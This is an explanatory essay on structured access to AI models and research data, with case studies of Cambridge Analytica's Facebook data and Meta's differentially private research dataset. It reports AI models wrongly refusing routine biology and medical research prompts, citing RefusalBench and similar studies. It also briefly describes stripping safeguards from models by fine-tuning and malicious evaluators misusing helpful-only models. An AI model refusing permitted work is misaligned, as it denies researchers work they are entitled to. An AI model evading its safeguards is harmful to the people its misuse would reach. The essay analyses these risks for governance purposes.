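# Structured access to AI models for research, and the limits of trusting stated purposes

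## What structured access is and what it asks of a researcher

Under structured access, the developer of an AI model keeps the model on its own computers and lets outsiders use or study it through an interface. The developer sets the conditions of access and can change them. Holders of health records and social media data have given researchers access in a similar way. Usually the applicant has to state what the access is for, and whoever holds the model or data has to decide how far to rely on that statement.

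The term comes from Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), a chapter written at the University of Oxford when AI laboratories mostly saw two ways of handling a new model. They could keep it to themselves or publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let anyone run and alter it. Shevlane's shorter companion piece, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, argues that nobody can see or stop the misuse of a published model. It also argues that withholding a model wastes its useful applications and prevents the outside study that would help make it safe. Shevlane proposed structured access as a middle course to prevent misuse while allowing safety research.

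The working example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Researchers sent it text and received text back through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program exchange data with another. Companies needed OpenAI's approval before they built products on it. OpenAI prohibited some uses, such as targeted political advertising, and could monitor customers' use and cut off those who broke its rules. Outsiders were still able to test the model's truthfulness and study its biases.

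Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction, built by the developer, that prevents people from using a model harmfully, whether intentionally or not, and from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the model. Preventing copying helps prevent misuse because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

A developer can restrict how a model is used by changing the model itself or by controlling who gets access. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data or turn away applicants who want to use the model for diagnosis. Screening applicants relies heavily on what they say they want, because the model will answer medical questions from anyone who gets access.

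Shevlane thought that publishing most of a model and withholding the dangerous part, though simpler, could not work for dual-use technology, which can serve both protective and harmful ends. Users would know either too little to run the model at all or enough to run it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers had tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive output. They released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. Developers also can't take back published information or stop recipients from passing it on, which is a problem when a technology's harms may appear only after it has spread.

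Shevlane also raised the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies that have products to sell. Shevlane replied that open release gives more people the freedom to use a model but gives nobody a say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) takes up that idea and would have regulators run the tiers, sorting users partly by purpose. Governments have also intervened more directly. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that Anthropic took two new models offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US directive against their use by foreign nationals. One of them came back two weeks later for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Developers can therefore withdraw a hosted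 model, but they may do so because a government requires it.

### From answers only to a full copy

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options for releasing a model into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. For research, it also matters how much of the model's internals a person can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) describes this with terms from software testing. Black-box users send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box users also see some of the internals, such as the activity of inner neurons or the probabilities behind each output. White-box users have full access, including to the weights, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples.

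What the developer keeps at each step is roughly this:

| Access | What the developer can see | What the developer can limit | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Prompts and answers, if it keeps them | Who asks, how often and for which uses | All further use, but not answers already saved |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Also the training examples and the use of the altered model | Which changes to allow | The altered model too, since it stays on the developer's servers |
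| Internals through an interface | Also the code that researchers run and the results they receive | Which parts they may inspect and what may leave | Further inspection, but not what they have learned |
| Full copy of the weights | Nothing, unless the user reports it | Little beyond the terms of a licence | In practice, nothing |

Even the access in the top row can expose a model to theft, because someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model on them, which engineers call distillation. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence institute RUSI that Google supported, rates this as a medium risk. It gives its highest overall risk rating to access that lets outsiders change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, because they can remove safeguards or plant hidden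 behaviour. The ratings are expert judgement, and the report calls them indicative.

Researchers can get deep access to a model without having a copy of it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers run whatever processes they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. Shevlane describes a similar scheme in which researchers submit their code and receive the results, as in some analysis of health data. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that the tools for such access must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

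A developer loses control of a model once others have a full copy. "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled," according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anyone with a copy, researcher or not, can experiment on the model without permission. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and notes that users can trivially switch off any external filter that ships with the weights. It also credits the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible.

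Between these extremes, Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, propose "minimally sufficient access". Researchers would get only the access their project needs, and those who have earned more trust would get more sensitive forms of it. Different kinds of safety research need very different access, and the developer would still have to find out what each project is and whom to trust. Bucknall and Trager concede that even defining research is hard.

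### Four controls

The simplest control is a purpose declaration, in which the applicant states what the access will be used for. This gives the holder a claim to compare with the applicant's later conduct. A data use agreement can turn the claim into a contract, in which the researcher promises to keep to the approved purpose and not to pass the data on. Neither document shows that the claim is true. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which deals with a related problem, therefore adds a second step. The customer declares a line of business and intended workloads, and someone then compares the declaration with official records. Unusually heavy computing by a biology laboratory, for instance, could be flagged. Checking a declaration against outside evidence in this way is vetting, and it can show that a purpose is plausible for this applicant but not that it is the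 real one.

A know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice familiar from banking, uses identity documents or business records to establish who a person or organisation is, but not what they intend. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes KYC more broadly, as verifying "the identity and intent of clients", but part of what it would collect is documentation of intended AI projects, which is again a declaration of purpose. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on giving cyber defenders early access to AI, separates the steps. An applicant describes the intended use, the developer runs identity checks, the approved user logs in with a hardware key, and the approval may need regular renewal. The hardware key addresses whether the person logging in is still the person who passed the identity check, which a passport check cannot do.

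An audit log is a record, kept for review, of who used a system, when and for what. Charnock and colleagues describe it as covering who connected to a server, which files they opened and which operations they ran. A reviewer can learn from the log what an account did, but often not why. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *Sharing powerful AI models*, a commenter pointed out that thorough monitoring takes a lot of labour and that people with prohibited aims have strong reasons to hide them. Software can do much of the reading, but a question about a protein may look the same whoever types it. Some customers also want zero data retention for confidentiality, which means the provider keeps no prompts or answers to review.

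The strictest of the four is the secure research enclave, a controlled computing environment where researchers work on data or a model that they cannot copy out. Staff may also review results before they leave, a step called output checking. An enclave is meant to keep the material inside, but it doesn't establish whether the work done there is sound or safe, and it can't control what people remember. Charnock and colleagues mention evaluators who work for several AI companies and could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

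### How a declared purpose fails

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a declared use of computing power can break the rules either because the declaration is false or because it honestly describes something the rules forbid. Access to data and models can go wrong in two further ways, because it lasts for months or years and can change hands.

A researcher's stated purpose may be false from the start. Charnock and colleagues imagine a malicious evaluator who obtains a "helpful-only" model, one that does not refuse requests, and uses it for a cyberattack. Vetting might stop such a person from getting access, but once they have it, the developer depends on logs.

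An applicant's purpose can also change after access is granted. The applicant may have told the truth when applying, but then the project grew, the funding shifted or a new use turned up. Shevlane gives the mild example of a company that promises to confine its chatbot to mathematics and gradually makes it more open-ended. No entry check can catch this, so the developer has to keep checking how the model is used or ask the applicant again.

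The access may also pass to someone else, as when data that the researcher Aleksandr Kogan gathered through a Facebook app reached the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Access to a model can change hands without anything being copied. Hurel and colleagues list stolen credentials, and accounts that stay open after the approved period, as dangers at every level of access. Resellers, which sell access through their own accounts, have a similar effect because the developer may know who holds the account but not who is using the model.

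Finally, the declared work may itself be hazardous, even when everyone is honest and the right person does the approved work. An evaluator who probes a model's safety filters ends up with a description of their weak points, which would help an attacker if it leaked. Identity checks and vetting for honesty don't reduce this risk, so somebody has to judge the work itself. Hurel and colleagues would also require evaluators to report dual-use capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours.

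These are all reasons for caution, but too much caution can shut out honest researchers. Seven of the twelve researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed said that lack of access can decide whether a project happens at all. Promises of wider access can also fall short. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot of a scheme for "employee level" access was much more restrictive than that phrase suggests.

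Models that refuse requests on their own make the same mistake, and researchers can measure it. Weidener and Brkić (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put identical biology research prompts to 19 leading models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, and the model that did this best ranked seventh by refusal rate. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) records refusals of ordinary medical exam questions on anatomy and physiology. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), leading models both missed many concealed threats and turned down a significant share of routine research tasks. The same study argues that a platform for verified life scientists should not have to meet the standard set for a consumer assistant open to everyone. This argument supports trusted access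 programmes, which relax a model's safeguards for verified users, but these programmes again raise the problem of what verification can establish.

Wrongful refusals are also harder to notice than leaks, because a study that never took place leaves no incident to investigate. With that in mind, five questions apply to every case, whether the thing at stake is a set of Facebook profiles or a frontier model:

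1. What did the applicant declare?
2. What did the holder check, and against what evidence?
3. What failed: the truth of the purpose, its stability, the custody of the access, the safety of the work, or the treatment of honest applicants?
4. How did anyone discover it, and was it the holder who did?
5. What could the holder still undo by then?

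## Facebook and the Cambridge researcher, 2013 to 2018

In 2014 and 2015 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, used an app that had begun as an academic research tool to collect Facebook data on tens of millions of people. He passed data on about 30 million of them to SCL Elections, the parent of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015 but did not acknowledge it publicly until March 2018.

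Three regulators later reconstructed the events: Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers; and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which acts against those that mislead investors. The two American accounts are allegations in cases that Kogan and Facebook settled. Kogan gave British MPs his own account in April 2018, recorded in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). SCL and Cambridge Analytica shared staff and a chief, Alexander Nix, and Kogan told the MPs he was not clear how the two companies differed.

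### What Facebook gave any developer

From 2008, outside developers could request user data through the first version of Facebook's Graph API. According to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), when a person authorised an app, it could also collect data about their friends unless privacy settings prevented it. The data on friends covered names, gender, birth dates, current cities, tagged photographs and the pages they had liked. The app could also collect its own users' timeline posts, email addresses and messages.

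Developers did not have to justify any of this in advance. Kogan testified that, before 2014, "You would just say what you wanted and they would give it to you." Facebook instead restricted the purposes for which developers could use the data once they had it, through its Platform Policy, which they accepted when they created an app. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2019) against Facebook, the policy had banned developers since at least 2012 from selling user data or transferring it to anyone who meant to profit from it.

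Facebook was even less formal with academics it knew. In 2013 its employees sent Kogan aggregated datasets, such as monthly counts of new friendships between pairs of countries, without a signed agreement, which followed perhaps a year later. The datasets did not identify anyone and were not the data Cambridge Analytica received, but sharing them made Kogan a familiar collaborator. Witnesses also told the ICO about frequent meetings with researchers and travel paid for by Facebook.

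### From laboratory app to company

Kogan created the app in November 2013 and named it after his laboratory, the Cambridge Prosociality and Well-Being Lab. He testified that its first participants gave their data for academic research, that the laboratory did not collect their names, and that he never sold this early data.

Cambridge Analytica approached Kogan in early 2014. It wanted to target political advertising by personality, and other Cambridge researchers had shown that the pages people like on Facebook can predict their personality traits. One of those researchers, David Stillwell, already held a large dataset from a quiz called myPersonality. Stillwell refused to share it, citing data protection concerns. Kogan agrees that Stillwell withheld the dataset, on the grounds that participants had given the data for academic work, but says Stillwell then offered to supply predictive models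 instead and dropped out over the price. Kogan had fallen out with Stillwell's centre, so his account of the price deserves some caution.

In April 2014 Facebook announced a new version of its interface that would not supply friends' data. It would apply to new apps immediately, while existing apps had a year to adjust. The FTC's *Complaint* against Kogan and Nix alleges that this also made Kogan an appealing partner for the company, because his app was old enough to keep its access to friends' data.

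On 6 May 2014 Kogan asked Facebook to extend that access beyond the one-year limit, for research. Facebook refused because the request would breach its terms, as ICO (2020) told Parliament in its final letter on the case. Facebook still let the app run until the one-year limit expired. On 29 May Kogan incorporated a company, Global Science Research (GSR). On 4 June GSR signed a contract with SCL to collect Facebook data in 11 US states, compute personality scores, match them to voter records and send SCL the results. Kogan then gave the app a new name and new terms without changing its programming.

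The data collection relied on a small paid sample. Over the summer, the survey firm Qualtrics recruited participants, who answered personality questions and gave the app access to their Facebook accounts. Kogan said each participant cost three to four dollars, which Cambridge Analytica paid. He and his business partner, Joseph Chancellor, used the answers to train a model that predicted personality from page likes alone. They could then use the model to score the participants' friends, who had not answered the questions.

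Published figures for the scale differ because they count different groups:

| Group | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People who used the app | 250,000 to 270,000 in the US (FTC); up to about 320,000 in all (ICO) |
| Friends whose data the app took through its US users | 50 to 65 million (FTC) |
| Everyone whose data the app took, worldwide | Up to 87 million (Facebook's estimate) |
| People whose data reached Cambridge Analytica | About 30 million, all in the US (ICO) |

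GSR kept the full dataset, which Kogan described as his reward because he hoped to use it in his research. Payment came later, under a second contract in January 2015, for which GSR supplied data for the other 39 states. The price was £230,000 according to Kogan and £200,000 according to the SEC. An addendum in April added some of the underlying Facebook data, including whether people had liked any of about 500 pages chosen by Cambridge Analytica. Kogan testified that he became aware in March 2015 that his work conflicted with Facebook's policy. The FTC dates the final transfer to May, which would mean that he continued after he knew.

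Besides supplying Cambridge Analytica, GSR gave a broader dataset, including raw Facebook data, to Eunoia Technologies. Eunoia's founder, Christopher Wylie, had left SCL and later became the affair's best-known whistleblower. Kogan also shared anonymised versions of the data with his university and a collaborator in Toronto.

### What Kogan told users and Facebook

The app's new terms described its purpose as research into how Facebook data can predict aspects of people's lives. Further down, in denser paragraphs, they gave GSR the right to sell the data for any purpose. The terms did not mention politics. Kogan said that Wylie had supplied the wording, and conceded that he should have insisted that they mention political use.

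Few participants would have read the terms, but all of them saw the request for access to their accounts. According to the FTC, about half at first refused to grant it. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica then added a promise that the app would not download names "or any other identifiable information". But the app recorded each participant's Facebook user ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile.

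Kogan agreed in 2013 to follow Facebook's Platform Policy, and in May 2014 he told the company he wanted longer access for research. *The long arm of data privacy*, a summary by the law firm Edwin Coe, says the app also broke a specific undertaking its operator had given Facebook. At the hearing the committee's chair quoted a Facebook lawyer who had called the work a "scam" and a "fraud" and said that Kogan had lied to the company.

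Kogan replied that he had overlooked the developer policy until 2015, and that a policy Facebook never applied was not really its policy. He said that terms allowing the sale of data had been on the platform for at least a year and a half and nobody at Facebook had objected. He also said there was "no obvious review process" and that a developer could rename an app, rewrite its description and terms, and press save.

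Kogan's complaint about enforcement does not clear him, because he admitted that his actions were inconsistent with the policy's wording. Separately, the ICO found that Facebook had failed to make suitable checks on apps and developers. It is less clear whether the May 2014 request was a lie. Kogan had been talking to SCL for months and signed the contract four weeks later, so "research" looks like an incomplete description of his purpose at best. But he did have research plans for the data, and the request concerned access after the grace period, when the SCL collection would be over.

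### The checks that nobody made

In audits of Facebook in 2011 and 2012, the Irish data protection regulator raised concerns about how much control people had over the data apps could get about them through their friends. In 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access, but it let existing apps keep it for another year. Cambridge Analytica obtained its data during that year.

Facebook had a second opportunity to examine Kogan's app in May 2014, when someone at the company read his application, decided that it broke the rules, and refused it. Facebook does not seem to have asked what the app was already doing, and within weeks Kogan had converted it to commercial use.

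The University of Cambridge might also have intervened. Kogan had ethics approval for his academic studies, but he told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that there was "no real mechanism" for seeking it for his company, GSR, because the university oversees only academic work. GSR could collect the data outside that process, and Kogan could then apply to bring it into the university under a data transfer agreement. He had registered GSR at his college address, which he said also needed no approval.

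John Rust, who headed Stillwell's centre, complained to the university about Kogan's dealings with SCL, and in June 2014 SCL's director of analytics wrote to the university in Kogan's defence. Kogan said the quarrel was over a promised $500,000. Even so, before most of the data had been collected, the university had learned from the quarrel that one of its lecturers was working with an election consultancy on personality data.

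### Deletion certificates

On 11 December 2015 *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica was using data from millions of Facebook users. A Facebook employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica the same day. Within days, both confirmed that Kogan had handed over personality scores, but neither disclosed that he had also handed over raw Facebook data. Facebook told them to delete what they had, and Cambridge Analytica said it had.

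In June 2016 Kogan signed a settlement with Facebook and attached a signed certificate that he had deleted the data. In the certificate he disclosed the raw data for the first time, so Facebook now knew that both parties had misinformed it six months earlier. Nix did not sign a similar certificate for SCL until April 2017. It stated that all the data had been "accounted for and permanently deleted".

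Kogan answered "None" when asked what Facebook had done to check. He thought checking would have been futile because an audit catches people who meant to comply and missed a few files, but a dishonest person can hide a hard drive under the mattress.

That is true of a determined cheat, but Cambridge Analytica was also disorganised. Its staff ran keyword searches for the data in early 2016. Around the time Nix signed, they were still deleting more of it from linked databases and backups, including a database named "kogan_import". An inspector with access to the servers in 2016 would have had a good chance of finding the remaining data. When the ICO searched the company's offices under a warrant in March 2018, it found passwords on sticky notes on the walls, and employees told it that models built from the Facebook data might have survived. In December 2019 the FTC alleged that other people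 or organisations still held the data or models based on it.

Facebook had its own reasons for doubt. In September 2015, before the *Guardian* article, employees in its political advertising group called Cambridge Analytica "sketchy (to say the least)" and asked for an investigation into whether it was harvesting user data by automated means. In the second half of 2016, some of them could see that the firm was naming its advertising audiences after personality traits. The SEC said that more than 30 Facebook employees learned of Kogan's transfer, but in 2017 the company told reporters that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. Chancellor, the co-founder of GSR, had worked at Facebook since November 2015.

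Investors who sued Facebook also allege, in BLB&G's *Fourth Amended Complaint* (2025), that Facebook slowed the flow of data to Kogan's app while the collection was under way. If so, its systems detected the collection in time to stop it. Kogan told MPs that he had searched his records and found no sign of any slowdown.

### What the regulators imposed

In October 2018 the ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed. It found that Facebook had given developers access to people's information without clear enough consent and had not kept that information secure. Edwin Coe stresses that the app's breach of Facebook's rules did not excuse Facebook, because Facebook had not done enough to make sure the app followed them. Hunton's *UK ICO Imposes Maximum Fine on Facebook for Compromising User Data* reports that Facebook appealed and then settled, paying the fine without admitting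 liability.

The American penalties were far larger. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in July 2019 for deceiving users about their control over their information, a charge that went well beyond Kogan's app. Facebook also paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had told investors user data might be misused when it knew this had already happened.

The FTC charged Kogan only with deceiving participants by promising that the app would collect nothing identifiable. It did not charge him with breaking Facebook's policy or misdescribing his research. He and Nix accepted FTC orders that restrict their future business conduct and require them to destroy the data. Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, did not settle, and the FTC ruled against it in December 2019.

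In Britain, the ICO would have fined SCL heavily, but the company went into administration in May 2018. The ICO still prosecuted SCL for ignoring an order to give David Carroll, an American academic, the data it held on him, and SCL was fined £18,000. Nix is banned from serving as a company director for seven years.

### How much harm the data did

Kogan maintains that the data was nearly worthless for its apparent purpose, and he called the project "a colossal waste of money" for targeting Facebook advertisements. He gave the example of predicting age. Guessing 41, the average, for every American would be off by about 19 years, and a prediction from Facebook data as accurate as his personality scores would be off by about 18. He added that Facebook's own advertising tools could reach everyone on the platform, while his dataset covered about 15% of the population.

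Kogan has an obvious interest in this view, but the ICO's examination of Cambridge Analytica's servers partly supports it. The ICO concluded that the models were probably much less accurate on new people than on those whose data had trained them, and it found scepticism among the company's staff. It could not determine which campaigns had used which parts of the data, but it ruled out the Brexit referendum because the data covered only US voters. However, the FTC alleges that Cambridge Analytica reported very positive feedback from its clients, though the company may have been trying to encourage a supplier.

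Some scholars doubt that the access itself was wrong. The law professor Bambauer argues in *Cambridge Analytica and the Meaning of Privacy Harm* that most of the data on friends, apart from birth dates and current cities, was already public, and that anyone could in theory have copied it from the web. Bambauer also warns that laws against drawing inferences from data without consent would restrict much ordinary research and product testing. These are good reasons not to treat every use of the interface as a breach, but they are a weaker defence of this project, which matched profiles to named voters after misleading the people who gave access. Bambauer accepts that even public information can be more or less obscure.

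### Would a truthful declaration have helped?

Kogan's purpose was probably genuine when he built the app. It changed when a paying client appeared, and nothing in Facebook's system tied his access to the original purpose. The data then passed to organisations with which Facebook had no agreement about it, so Facebook also lost control of it. The outright falsehoods were told later, to the survey's participants and, after the press reports, to Facebook.

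A truthful statement to Facebook would have mattered only if somebody had read it. The app's terms were nearly such a statement, since they openly claimed a right to sell data, which the Platform Policy forbade, but Facebook did not respond to them. Facebook did read Kogan's application of May 2014, and refused it even though he gave research as the reason. If he had written that an election consultancy would pay for the data, Facebook would have had a clear reason to close the app before data collection began that summer. No step in the process required him to disclose this, and no law then provided for outside vetting of researchers, though European Union law now does.

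Telling participants the truth might have made more difference. About half had refused access before the false promise appeared, even though they had not been told about the political purpose. By Kogan's estimate, each person who refused would also have kept an average of 200 to 300 friends out of the dataset.

GSR also bought access to Twitter data in 2015, as Fortune's *Twitter Sold Data Access to the Researcher...* (2018) reported. Kogan said the data was for brand reports, a commercial product that never found a client. Twitter required customers with the broadest access to explain how they would use the data and who the end users would be. It is not known what GSR declared, or whether anyone checked it. However, GSR received only a random sample of public posts from a five-month period, and had one day to collect it. Twitter reviewed the sale in 2018 and found that GSR had obtained no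 private data. A false answer to Twitter could therefore have exposed far less than one did at Facebook.

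## Meta's research programmes after Cambridge Analytica

After the Cambridge Analytica affair, Facebook offered academics data on terms meant to prevent a repeat. An independent commission, Social Science One, would choose the researchers, and Facebook would keep the data on its own servers. The main dataset arrived in February 2020, twenty months after the call for proposals, and omitted about half of Facebook's US users for its first year and a half. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, also disabled the accounts of researchers who collected data without its permission. It later closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking public posts, and replaced it with the more restricted Meta Content Library.

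### A commission between the company and the researchers

Companies that share data often want a say in what researchers publish, which undermines the research. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, King and Persily (2019) proposed to solve this by dividing academics into two groups. Senior scholars on a commission would see the company's data and systems under confidentiality agreements and give up the right to publish from them. Other academics would apply to the commission for data and publish whatever they found. *Gary King instrumental in developing new model for academic collaboration with industry*, published by IQSS, the Harvard institute that King directs, stresses that the company has no right to review results before publication.

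Facebook announced the partnership in April 2018, weeks after the scandal broke. King and Persily, a Stanford law professor, chaired the commission, and Social Science One compared their role to that of editors at an academic journal. Charitable foundations paid for the grants, and the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American non-profit, ran the competition. Unlike Aleksandr Kogan's app, the first grants went through independent peer review. International reviewers chose the grantees without input from Facebook, according to Social Science Space's *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees* (2019).

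The grantees had planned their projects around a dataset that Facebook described in July 2018. It would cover web links (URLs) shared on Facebook, with counts of how many people in each demographic group had seen, clicked or shared each one. Facebook delivered something much thinner in September 2019 and a fuller version the following February:

| | Described in July 2018 | "Light" version, September 2019 | Full version, February 2020 |
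|---|---|---|---|
| Links covered | Public links shared by at least 20 users | Links shared publicly more than about 100 times | Links shared publicly more than about 100 times |
| Users' characteristics | Age, gender, political leaning | None | Age and gender, plus political leaning in the US |
| Place | States or similar regions | Only the country with the most shares | Country |
| Time of users' actions | Week | None | Month |
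| Counts | Exact | Random noise added | Random noise added |

The funders lost patience before the light version appeared. On 27 August 2019, *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019) reported that they had recommended winding the project down unless Facebook delivered the original data by 30 September. The SSRC paused its reviews but let existing grantees keep their money. In a joint reply, Social Science One and Facebook said the funders' support had been planned to last one year and that the work would continue.

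Facebook released the light dataset on 18 September, within the deadline, but it did not contain what the funders had asked for. That December, in a statement published by Social Science One, the programme's European advisers called the dataset "extremely limited in scientific value" and said the funders had begun to withdraw. For *Dear Differential Privacy, Put Up or Shut Up*, Francis (2020) contacted the twelve groups of grantees. Four replied, and all four were essentially unable to do the research they had proposed.

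King and Persily had expected the work to take two months. They wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that most of the delay came from negotiating over Facebook's "increasingly conservative views of privacy and the law", getting different parts of the company to agree, and waiting for it to build systems fit for sharing data. They had thought grouping the data by link, vetting the researchers and auditing every analysis would protect users well enough, but Facebook wanted protection that would work even if a researcher was dishonest.

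### How added noise hides a person

That protection was differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person. Suppose D and D′ are two versions of a database, identical except that D′ lacks one person's records. A method M of publishing statistics is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

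and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, including the person's records can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The publisher achieves this by adding random noise to each figure, so that someone who sees the result cannot tell whether a small difference comes from a real person or from chance.

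*A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a post on the blog *Ted is writing things*, lists the settings Facebook chose. For any one type of action, such as sharing, ε is 0.41 and δ is 1 in 100,000 for 99% of users. Since e^0.41 is about 1.5, a result that had a 10% chance without someone's shares has at most about a 15% chance with them. If an attacker combines every type of action, ε rises to 1.69 for 96.6% of users, and the chance of a result can increase by a factor of up to about 5.4.

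The amount of noise depends on how often people do the thing being counted. Facebook used Gaussian noise with standard deviation √(k/2ρ), where ρ is a privacy setting of about 0.005 and k is the number of actions by a user at the 99th percentile of activity. For most emoji reactions, k is 1 and the dataset's codebook gives a standard deviation of 10. For views, the standard deviation is 2,228, because a user at that percentile sees roughly 50,000 links and the noise has to hide all of them.

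Take two links in a single row of the data, which covers one month, one country and one demographic group. A million people in the group saw the first link and 500 saw the second. Noise with a standard deviation of 2,228 stays within about 4,370 of zero 95% of the time:

- The published figure for the first link will usually fall between 995,630 and 1,004,370, an error of less than half a percent.
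- The figure for the second will usually fall between −3,870 and 4,870. It has about a 41% chance of being negative.

Noise can still hide the second link's views even after its rows are added together. A link's total for one country outside the US combines 651 rows (three genders, seven age groups and 31 months), and the noise in that total has a standard deviation of 2,228 × √651, or about 57,000. A link with 50,000 views could therefore be indistinguishable from one with none. Averages over many links are much more accurate because the errors partly cancel. Across 10,000 rows, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 22 views.

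This suits research on broad patterns but works badly for studying a small disinformation campaign, which may involve a handful of obscure links. Even for broad patterns, researchers have to allow for the noise. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that ignoring it can make a relationship look weaker or stronger than it is, or reverse its apparent direction, and they provide corrections for common methods.

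### What researchers could learn

The full dataset summarised 38 million links in more than 10 trillion numbers, including how many people had seen each link. King and Persily said that no internet company had ever given academics such exposure data. Researchers queried the dataset on Facebook's servers. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* forbids them to scrape the linked pages.

Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) used the data in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* to track Americans' news reading from 2017 to 2020. They found two abrupt changes in engagement, in early 2018 and early 2020, each close in time to a known change in how Facebook ranked posts. Both times, the gap between what liberals and conservatives read widened, and the quality of the news fell. The study could not establish that the ranking changes were the cause, partly because the pandemic began at the same time as the second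 shift. It covered only the most viewed news sites, where the noise was negligible compared with the counts.

Another privacy measure distorted some findings more than the noise did, although the noise attracted most of the complaints. Facebook left out links with fewer than about 100 public shares, to avoid exposing things like family photo albums. *Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) compared the dataset with records of the web pages that a representative panel of Americans visited from Facebook on desktop computers. In December 2018, sites known for fake news received 10% of clicks in Facebook's dataset, compared with 2.5% in the panel's records.

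To find out why, the researchers looked up the panel's links in Facebook's dataset. It contained 84% of the fake news links, 50% of the other news links and only 23% of the rest. People tend to share fake news publicly, so it passed the threshold more often than, for example, a shopping advertisement. When they dropped the panel's links missing from Facebook's dataset, the fake news share in the panel rose to 7%, so the threshold probably explains much of the gap. They suggested listing rarely shared links by website only, which would hide the photo album but still let researchers count the visits.

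### The missing half

In September 2021 Facebook told researchers that the dataset had a much larger gap. Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that it covered only about half of the company's US users, those who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Researchers studying polarisation had not known that their data left out the less politically engaged users.

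Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error when he noticed that the researchers' data did not match a report Facebook had published the month before on its most widely viewed content, according to Feinberg in *The Independent*. Neither the noise nor the secure servers would have revealed the problem. Because outsiders could not inspect the original records, they needed a second set of figures from Facebook, which the company happened to publish for other reasons.

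Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes King as saying that at least 110 researchers had received the flawed data. Persily, who had left the commission by then, called the error "a fundamental breach of promises Facebook made to the research community".

Facebook corrected the data, which had left out half of its American users. The error's effect varied from study to study. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their analysis for an addendum and found that their results changed little. They also found that the error had overstated the share of clicks that went to fake news, which made Facebook look worse than it was. This counts against the suspicion that Facebook left the users out to flatter itself, but it does not excuse the company for missing them after spending months perfecting the noise it added to the data.

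### The Ad Observatory

Other researchers avoided Facebook's programmes by asking users for data directly. The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, offered volunteers a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they had been targeted. Facebook's public archive of political advertisements lacked much of the targeting information. The project also found political advertisements that Facebook had failed to label.

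Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to the advertising archive and CrowdTangle. Facebook said the extension scraped data in breach of the company's terms and collected information about people who had not installed it or agreed to take part. It also said it was acting in line with the privacy programme required by its 2019 settlement with the FTC.

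The researchers replied that the people in question were advertisers, whose ads were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. This was an important difference from Kogan's app, which had collected friends' data. The Ad Observatory's volunteers also knew what the project was for.

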